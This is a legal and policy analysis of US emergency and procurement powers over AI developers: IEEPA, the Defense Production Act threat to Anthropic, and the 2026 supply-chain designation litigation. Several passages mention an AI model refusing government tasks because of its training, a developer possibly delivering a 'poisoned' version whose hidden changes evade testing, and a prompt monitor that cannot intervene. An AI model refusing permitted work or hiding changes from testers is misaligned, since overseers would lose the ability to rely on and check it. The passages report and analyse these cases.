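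Trump therefore kept a broad tariff policy, but he lost the freedom to set any rate for any length of time. The government also lost revenue, at least for a while. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reports that monthly tariff income fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026.

### Using IEEPA against an AI developer

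A foreign state's attempt to steal a model would probably count as a threat from outside the United States. The president might not need to declare a new emergency. The Biden administration used IEEPA to propose that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. For that proposal, it relied on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

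No court has ruled on most of the orders in the table, so the answers are judgements based on the statute and the tariff ruling.

| Order to a developer or its investors | Would IEEPA support it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop dealing with named foreign people or companies | Yes | Presidents routinely use IEEPA for this |
| Freeze a foreign investor's shares | Yes | The investor could not sell or vote them, but would still own them |
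| Transfer those shares to the government | Rarely | It requires hostilities or an attack in which the investor took part or helped |
| Report on foreign customers | Probably | The president can demand records of foreign-linked dealings |
| Pass safety tests before selling abroad | Possibly | The exemption for information might apply |
| Hand over the weights or let officials run the company | Very unlikely | IEEPA controls foreign-linked dealings and has no general power to take over a business |

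A government lawyer trying to justify running an AI company under IEEPA would probably start with the words "any interest". The act lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreigner has any interest, and a developer listed on the stock market is likely to have some foreign shareholders. On the most literal reading, a few foreign-owned shares might give the president power over a whole data centre. Since most developers sell abroad, the lawyer could also quote the majority's remark that IEEPA covers "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

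The developer would have good replies. A shareholder owns shares, not the company's computers. Justice Jackson noted that a 1941 amendment to IEEPA's predecessor let the president take foreign-owned property and use it for the country's benefit, and that Congress left this power out of IEEPA. Justice Kagan argued that an unlimited tariff power in IEEPA would make the careful limits in other tariff laws pointless. By the same reasoning, a power to seize any company with a foreign shareholder would let presidents avoid the conditions in the seizure laws, such as the 60-day wait for large military orders.

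The tariffs raised money for the government but gave it no control over a company, so the scores for this case reflect the control that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would probably give it over an AI developer. Stopping is rated partial because the president could block many of the developer's foreign dealings but not a domestic release. Service, terms, direction and custody are all rated low.

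### Are model weights "informational materials"?

If model weights count as informational materials, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from sending them abroad. Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks.

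The developer could argue that weights are a file of numbers and that the list of examples is not exhaustive. The government could answer that the examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues, about free speech, that weights tell a computer what to do and that people cannot read them. But the list includes CD-ROMs, which can also hold software, so it does not settle whether weights qualify. A model's written answers look more like information than its weights do, so a president might find the answers harder to block.

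The exemption does not apply to material covered by espionage law or by certain export controls. In 2018 Congress repealed the export provisions that the exemption cites but did not update the citation, which leaves room for legal dispute. The Institute considers it unclear whether the exemption covers sending weights overseas. Even a developer that proved it does would still have to comply with export-control law, which is a separate source of government power.

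### How far the ruling restrains a president

The ruling is good evidence that the Supreme Court will sometimes refuse a president an emergency power he considers vital. Trump had appointed two of the six justices who ruled against him. His administration began paying refunds around 11 May and had returned about $100 billion by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). But it still resisted paying everyone. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in November lawyers for importers were asking a court to order automatic refunds, with $166 billion at stake.

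The Supreme Court ruled about a year after the first tariffs. By contrast, Truman held the steel mills for only 55 days. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts put their decisions on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. A year's delay would matter far more to an AI developer than to an importer, because the government can refund a tariff with interest but cannot reliably give back a model it has copied.

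The Court also did not limit the president's freedom to decide what counts as an emergency. The government argued that judges could not review his declarations. The challengers argued that the tariffs did not address an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, but the majority did not rule on that argument. A president could still declare an emergency over AI, and a developer would have a better chance of challenging the powers he used than the declaration.

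Trump could replace his tariffs quickly because Congress had passed several other tariff laws. A president who lost an IEEPA case against an AI developer would have fewer alternatives for taking control of it. The remaining seizure laws are poorly suited to AI models, so the president would have good reason to try the Defense Production Act instead.

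## The Defense Production Act and the ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, four days after the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude. He warned that if Anthropic refused, the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it. The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government's legal position depended on exactly what it ordered Anthropic to do.

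### What the president can order

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 for the Korean War. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out. The president may use three of them on any industry:

- *Priority.* He may require a company to carry out defence orders ahead of its other work.
- *Compelled acceptance.* To secure that priority, he may require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the order.
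- *Allocation.* He may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, and on whatever conditions, he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

The government regularly uses priority orders in defence procurement, including for software, but it uses allocation much less often. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, found that the government has barely used it since. Rozenshtein quotes his remark that its broad wording is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

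Title I of the DPA fits AI better than the surviving seizure laws do. The main peacetime seizure law covers only "articles or materials", but the DPA also covers services, which Congress added to the allocation power in 1991. The president can also use Title I without declaring an emergency or identifying a foreign threat, both of which IEEPA requires. Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly, using the DPA for baby formula as well as missiles. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy.

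Title I has two limits that could matter to a developer. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so a president could order Anthropic to do a job but could not use that power to make its researchers stay and do it. The president also may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. This second limit mentions materials but not services, so it might not help a developer that sells access to its model online.

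The DPA no longer lets the government take property. Only three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title II, which contained the powers to requisition and condemn property, lapsed in 1953. A president who wants to take possession of a data centre has to use another statute.

The government had used the DPA on AI developers once before. In a 2023 order, President Biden used Title VII, which lets the government demand information from companies, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Trump later revoked the order. The precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but the power to demand information is much weaker than the power to give companies orders. Republicans had still called Biden's reporting rule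 "overreach".

### Grounds for refusing

A government order that carries a DPA priority rating is a "rated order". The Commerce Department regulation 15 C.F.R. 700.13, reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, sets out when a company may refuse one. A company must generally accept every rated order. It cannot refuse because it has already promised its capacity to commercial customers, so a developer could not refuse on the grounds that its computers were already in use. It also may not charge the government more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable commercial order.

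The regulation does allow some refusals. Three of the grounds could apply to an AI developer:

- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for something the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The order is for something the company makes only for its own use and has not supplied to anyone in the past two years.

The last of these could protect the weights of a developer that sells access to its models but never sells the weights. It could also protect an unreleased model that the developer uses internally.

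But all three grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Commerce Department answers to the same president as the Pentagon, so a determined administration could remove these defences by having Commerce direct otherwise. The developer would then have to argue that the statute itself did not authorise the order.

A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, for which the U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets a maximum of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, as a parallel rule in the eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies* confirms. Executives who defied that order would be in contempt of court.

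### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two exclusions, which ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to add standard language allowing "any lawful use" to all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop the exclusions, and Hegseth's ultimatum gave it three days to comply, although the 180 days ran until about July.

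The case for the Pentagon is that elected officials, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the armed forces use their tools, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier added its own moral conditions, a commander might have to consult a contract before acting, and a company might interpret an ambiguous clause against the government during a crisis. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would still leave the military bound by the Constitution, statute and the laws of war.

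Anthropic's defenders can answer that a vendor that declines to sell for two purposes is not commanding the army. The Pentagon knew about the exclusions when it signed and was free to buy from someone else, even if officials preferred Claude. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

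The word "lawful" also offers less protection where Congress has written few rules. Rozenshtein thinks Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should decide the limits on military AI. He also thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. His proposal answers the objection that a company's veto is undemocratic, since members of Congress are elected too. But someone still has to set the terms until Congress legislates.

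### Priority access to Claude

The least controversial order Hegseth could have given would have required Anthropic to supply the version of Claude it already sold and to serve the Pentagon first. If Anthropic was short of computing power, its commercial customers would have had to wait. The government's authority to do this is well established, but such an order would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon was already using Claude and the dispute was about what it could use Claude for.

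### Claude without the contractual limits

Hegseth probably wanted the same model under a contract without the exclusions. Whether the DPA lets him demand that depends largely on whether Claude without the exclusions counts as a new product.

The government would say that it is not, because the weights and capabilities would be the same and only the terms would change. It could make this argument under the priority power and have the Commerce Department override Anthropic's right to insist on its usual terms. Or it could rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

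Anthropic would reply that its limits on use are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. If it held comparable commercial customers to the same limits, it could also point out that it was treating the Pentagon no worse than anyone else, which is all the regulation requires.

Anthropic has two further arguments based on the statute's wording. First, the president may compel a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to put defence work first, not to rewrite contracts. Second, "allocate" most naturally means sharing out something scarce, as officials did with copper in 1951. The Pentagon already had Claude, so it was not short of anything that an allocation could provide.

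Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thought that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. The word "conditions" seems to support that view, but a court that considered the power's purpose might well side with Anthropic.

Even if the Pentagon had won, Claude might still have refused some military tasks because of its training, as in jhallard's scenario.

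### A retrained Claude

The most extreme order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the DPA lets the government demand one.

Several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the view that the government can make a company accept a contract for something it does not normally make. In 2020 Trump used the DPA to get General Motors to build ventilators. But GM was already preparing to build them with a medical company, so no court had to decide whether he could have forced an unwilling company to do it. Baker thinks that if Congress had meant to grant such a power, the law ought to state it clearly. The major questions doctrine, which three justices had just applied to the tariffs, supports his view.

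The government's one good textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Officials could describe retraining as such development, then allocate Anthropic's development work as they would any other service.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in some cases by writing new software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, holding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In the best-known case, over a phone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, the FBI found another way to unlock it and dropped its request before an appeals court could rule.

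Hegseth would have had a stronger legal case than the FBI, because the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies in some ways, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws. But judges might share the New York court's reluctance to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

Forced retraining also raises a free-speech question. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. If decisions about training are editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to remove Claude's refusals might compel Anthropic to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could answer that it was ordering a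 tool, and that a model running on closed military systems would not be speaking to the public on Anthropic's behalf.

Even an order that survived all these challenges would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a disappointing model resulted from sabotage, half-hearted work or an honest failure, whereas they can check a delivery of steel by weighing it.

### The deadline passes

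If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest, according to Bullock, because refusing carries criminal penalties, and immediately asked a judge for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. Anthropic might have gotten a ruling faster than the steel companies did in 1952, because an order to change a contract is easier to suspend than a seizure that is keeping a war supplied.

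Anthropic kept its exclusions, and the Pentagon abandoned the DPA threat without issuing an order. It instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, which pushes a supplier out of defence work. Hegseth had already been calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk when he made the DPA threat. Rozenshtein pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with a DPA order, which would have rested on the claim that Claude was essential to national defence. Anthropic's lawyers would surely have raised the inconsistency in court.

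The outcome shows that a government with a broad statute and a strong wish to use it may still fail to get a developer to change its terms. It does not settle the legal question, because officials may have doubted that they would win or decided that a reluctant supplier was not worth having.

### The value of a threat

Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone could change Anthropic's behaviour. Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been the point, and quotes Baker's observation that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". A company facing an uncertain lawsuit against its own government may prefer to compromise, and the public may never learn of the threat.

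The ultimatum is weak evidence that governments would gain control of frontier AI through emergency powers, because Anthropic did not give in. The other developers that accepted "any lawful use" had reportedly done so before Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, so their agreement does not show that the threat worked. They may have wanted the contracts or had no objection to the terms.

The DPA came up again in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Trump administration wanted him back. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, relaying a Washington Post report, said that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered invoking the DPA to press the board into rehiring him. The Act doesn't let the president choose a company's executives, but an administration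 official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia switch production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that Hegseth, Feinberg or the under secretary had made any such proposal.

Nvidia's board did reinstate Huang, but apparently for other reasons. Vice President JD Vance had spoken privately with Huang and helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider him a national security threat. The Post's account, as relayed, does not show that anyone conveyed the DPA threat to the board.

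If the Post's account is right, the officials were considering using a lawful power over production to get something the law does not allow. In 1941 the War Department persuaded the directors of Air Associates to replace their managers, but only after the Army had seized the plant. Threatening Nvidia with less profitable orders might have achieved the same result without a seizure and with much less publicity. An AI developer would be vulnerable to similar pressure. The government could place large priority orders that left little computing power for training new models or serving paying customers, then offer to withdraw them if the company changed its policy. The developer could challenge the orders as a pretext, but each one might look lawful on its own.

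### Will the Act still be in force?

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congress has sometimes acted late, and the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all of the fighting in the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. Since then Congress has passed only short extensions, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September.

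The latest extension of the DPA is part of the stopgap law that funds the government this autumn. Section 2004 replaces "September 30, 2026" in the DPA's expiry clause with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

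By early December Congress had not agreed on a replacement. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration wanted it to last until the end of March, while some Democrats preferred February. Rosenberg (2026) described in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* a split over what else to include. Senate leaders were preparing a large package that could contain the annual defence policy bill, but House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. A new stopgap would not renew the DPA automatically, because the last one needed its own section to do so.

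A lapse would suspend the powers Hegseth threatened to use. It would not affect the older seizure laws, which are separate statutes, or the part of the DPA that covers voluntary agreements between government and industry, which does not expire. Congress has always revived the Act before, so a developer that defied an order because of a lapse might gain only a few weeks or months.

### The proposed reform

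The House has been working on a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to 30 September 2031 and change some of its powers. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In July the House narrowly passed a defence policy bill that included a renewal of the DPA through 2031, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

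The Congressional Research Service says the reform might narrow Title I, so that the president could use the priority power only to deal with a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the wording may be less restrictive. Representative Warren Davidson's version, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill, attaches the new condition to the existing limit on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. An order for one developer to serve the Pentagon would probably not count as such control, so the president might still not need an emergency. If he did, he could declare one himself or try to rely on one of the dozens already in force.

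Davidson's text would make other changes that matter to an AI developer. It would strike the words "or appropriate" from the main powers, so that the president would have to consider an order necessary to national defence. It would limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. It would also bar the government from using the DPA's funding powers to buy shares that would bring its stake in a company to 15 per cent or more, so officials could not use those powers to buy a developer outright.

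But the reform would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agency heads waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If that term covered AI models, an agency might be able to waive the rules that let a developer refuse an order for a product it does not sell. The reform would leave the central question of the February dispute unresolved, because the president could still use the allocation power to set "conditions", which the law would not define.

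### Scores for the five kinds of control

No court has ruled on a Title I order to an AI developer, so the scores are judgements based on the text of the law and on what happened in February.

| Kind of control | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Partial | The president could divert computing power to military work, but Title I has no express power to forbid a model's training or release |
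| Service | High | The government can put its orders first, and has long experience of doing so |
| Terms | Partial | The allocation power might override a developer's limits on use, but the threat of it did not move Anthropic |
| Direction | Low | An order to retrain a model would face serious legal challenges and need willing researchers |
| Custody | Low | The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and a developer could argue that its weights are for its own use only |

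If a security partnership had already given officials a working copy of Claude and the keys to it, Hegseth would not have needed to threaten Anthropic.

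## The supply-chain designation of Anthropic and the lawsuits, 2026

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026 to accept his terms, but Anthropic publicly refused the day before. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it had six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

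A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and he barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

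Some agencies obeyed within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and a State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws against sabotage

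Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first find in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The supplier gets no advance notice.

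The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and covers other agencies as well as the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set out its terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law defines supply-chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency decides, but the agency can delay both if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the decision.

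Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found that Congress had foreign companies in mind when it passed the 2018 law, such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They knew of only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

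The two laws let the government refuse to buy from a supplier and stop contractors from using that supplier in certain government work. They do not let the government take a model, make a company supply one or decide how the company trains it.

### Pressure through other companies

The contractor ban was a far greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of its own Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with cloud computing, are both major Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to operate if those two companies had followed Hegseth's ban literally. Congress had passed a law to impose comparable restrictions on Huawei.

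Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban. They asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Judge Lin refused, partly because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by quietly giving no more work to companies that ignored it. The ban could therefore still frighten a contractor into dropping Anthropic, even though it had no legal basis.

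Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but by then a court had blocked most of the measures.

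Endrias and Rozenshtein described Hegseth's approach as close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry", but that overstates the result. The government could have ruined Anthropic this way without gaining any say over its models, and the pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two exclusions. Officials still seemed to want a deal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

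### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases, because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. In the other case, number 3:26-cv-01996 in the Northern District of California, it made five claims:

- The government had punished it for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.
- The government had given it no chance to respond first, as the Fifth Amendment requires.
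- The designation and the contractor ban went beyond the 2010 law and had no reasoned basis.
- Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products.
- The agencies that obeyed him had imposed a penalty without legal authority.

On 26 March Judge Lin blocked Trump's order, the contractor ban and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. Anthropic had waited 27 days for this first court protection, about half as long as the steel companies waited to get their mills back in 1952. The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

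The relief was partial because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

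Judge Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued. She found that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that the designation broke the 2010 law's rules. The Pentagon's records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment was written by Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

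Anthropic lost one claim, which concerned Trump's own power and relied on the 1952 steel ruling. Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The steel case is a weak precedent here because a president who tells agencies what software to use has not taken over anyone's business. Judge Lin said a permanent injunction would follow in a separate order and refused the government's request to delay it by a week.

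The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. He also thought it was enough that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards.

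The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

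### The case for distrusting a supplier

The government's strongest argument was that the military cannot safely depend on a supplier that might withdraw or limit its support at a critical moment. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that the government had "a real argument about reliability".

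Michael said in a sworn statement, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A commander could hardly rely on that mid-operation. Judge Lin noted that the call concerned exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

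The two courts also disagreed about two incidents. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Judge Lin examined one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Katsas thought this left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin gave more weight to the undisputed fact that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that he had no objection to that use.

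Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes a more general worry that Katsas raised at the May hearing: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." That is a fair concern about any AI model, and a good reason to test Claude carefully or buy from someone else, but a poor one for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its private business. The government argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Judge Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies, and that Michael had never mentioned the problem in his assessment.

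The government's behaviour also weakened its claim that Claude was dangerous. Hegseth wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order.

### Who controls a copy on a Pentagon system

In his assessment of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he said under oath that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. To answer him, Anthropic had to explain who controls a model once it is running on a government system.

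Anthropic's main witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users, on Anthropic's partners' platforms since March 2025. Ramasamy said that Anthropic only provided the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copy after that. The table compares his evidence, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it, with the government's response.

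| Action | Anthropic's sworn evidence | The government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the Pentagon uses Claude | Anthropic cannot see the prompts. A monitor scores them for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | Did not dispute this |
| Changing the running copy | Anthropic cannot reach it, and it does not change on its own | First said Anthropic might do this, then dropped the claim |
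| Switching off the running copy | Anthropic cannot do this | First said Anthropic might do this, then dropped the claim |
| Replacing it with a new version | Anthropic trains the new model. The Pentagon and cloud companies test it before the Pentagon approves it | Agreed that it decides when to install a new model, but feared hidden changes |
| Enforcing the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Anthropic can rely only on the contract | Feared that Anthropic would build its own policies into a future model |

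The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, but the monitor on Claude Gov cannot intervene.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the government had just as strong an interest in proving that it could. The government had begun auditing the Anthropic software on its systems, yet it produced no evidence against Ramasamy's account. In a second statement on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The D.C. Circuit majority also gave reasons that do not depend on a remote off switch. They concern restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery and doubts about what its contract allows.

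This is strong evidence that a developer can lose practical control of a model once a copy is on a government system. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have sued for breach of contract, but it could not have seen the prompts or stopped the model. It would probably have learned of the breach only from an official, a contractor or a journalist.

### The next version

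The developer still has some influence over the copy it delivers, because trained refusals stay in the weights no matter who owns the machines. Ramasamy said that engineers cannot update Claude the way they update ordinary software. Anthropic must train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

By the summer the government had based its case on this stage. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version, with changes the Pentagon would not notice because nobody can fully inspect how a model works. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each model on prompts that imitate real work and compares the results with those of earlier models and people. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the testers did not think of, so the government's worry was reasonable in principle. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate.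 It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a rival supplier that had accepted every Pentagon term could hide a flaw just as easily.

The supply of new versions also gives a developer bargaining power. Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." On 7 April, less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems against attack. It gave government partners access, and ten days later its chief executive talked with senior White House officials about working together. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos around that time. The Pentagon's older copies of Claude still worked but were no substitute for the new model.

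The scores separate what the government got from the designation from what it already had through the copies on its systems.

| Kind of control | From the designation | From the copies already on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Low: Anthropic could still train and release models | Low: the Pentagon could stop using its own copies but no others |
| Service | Low: the aim was to end the service | High for the installed model, which Anthropic could not switch off |
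| Terms | Low: Anthropic kept its two exclusions | Partial: Anthropic could not see or block a breach, but trained refusals remained |
| Direction | Low: Anthropic decided what to train | Low: the Pentagon could test and reject new models but relied on Anthropic to make them |
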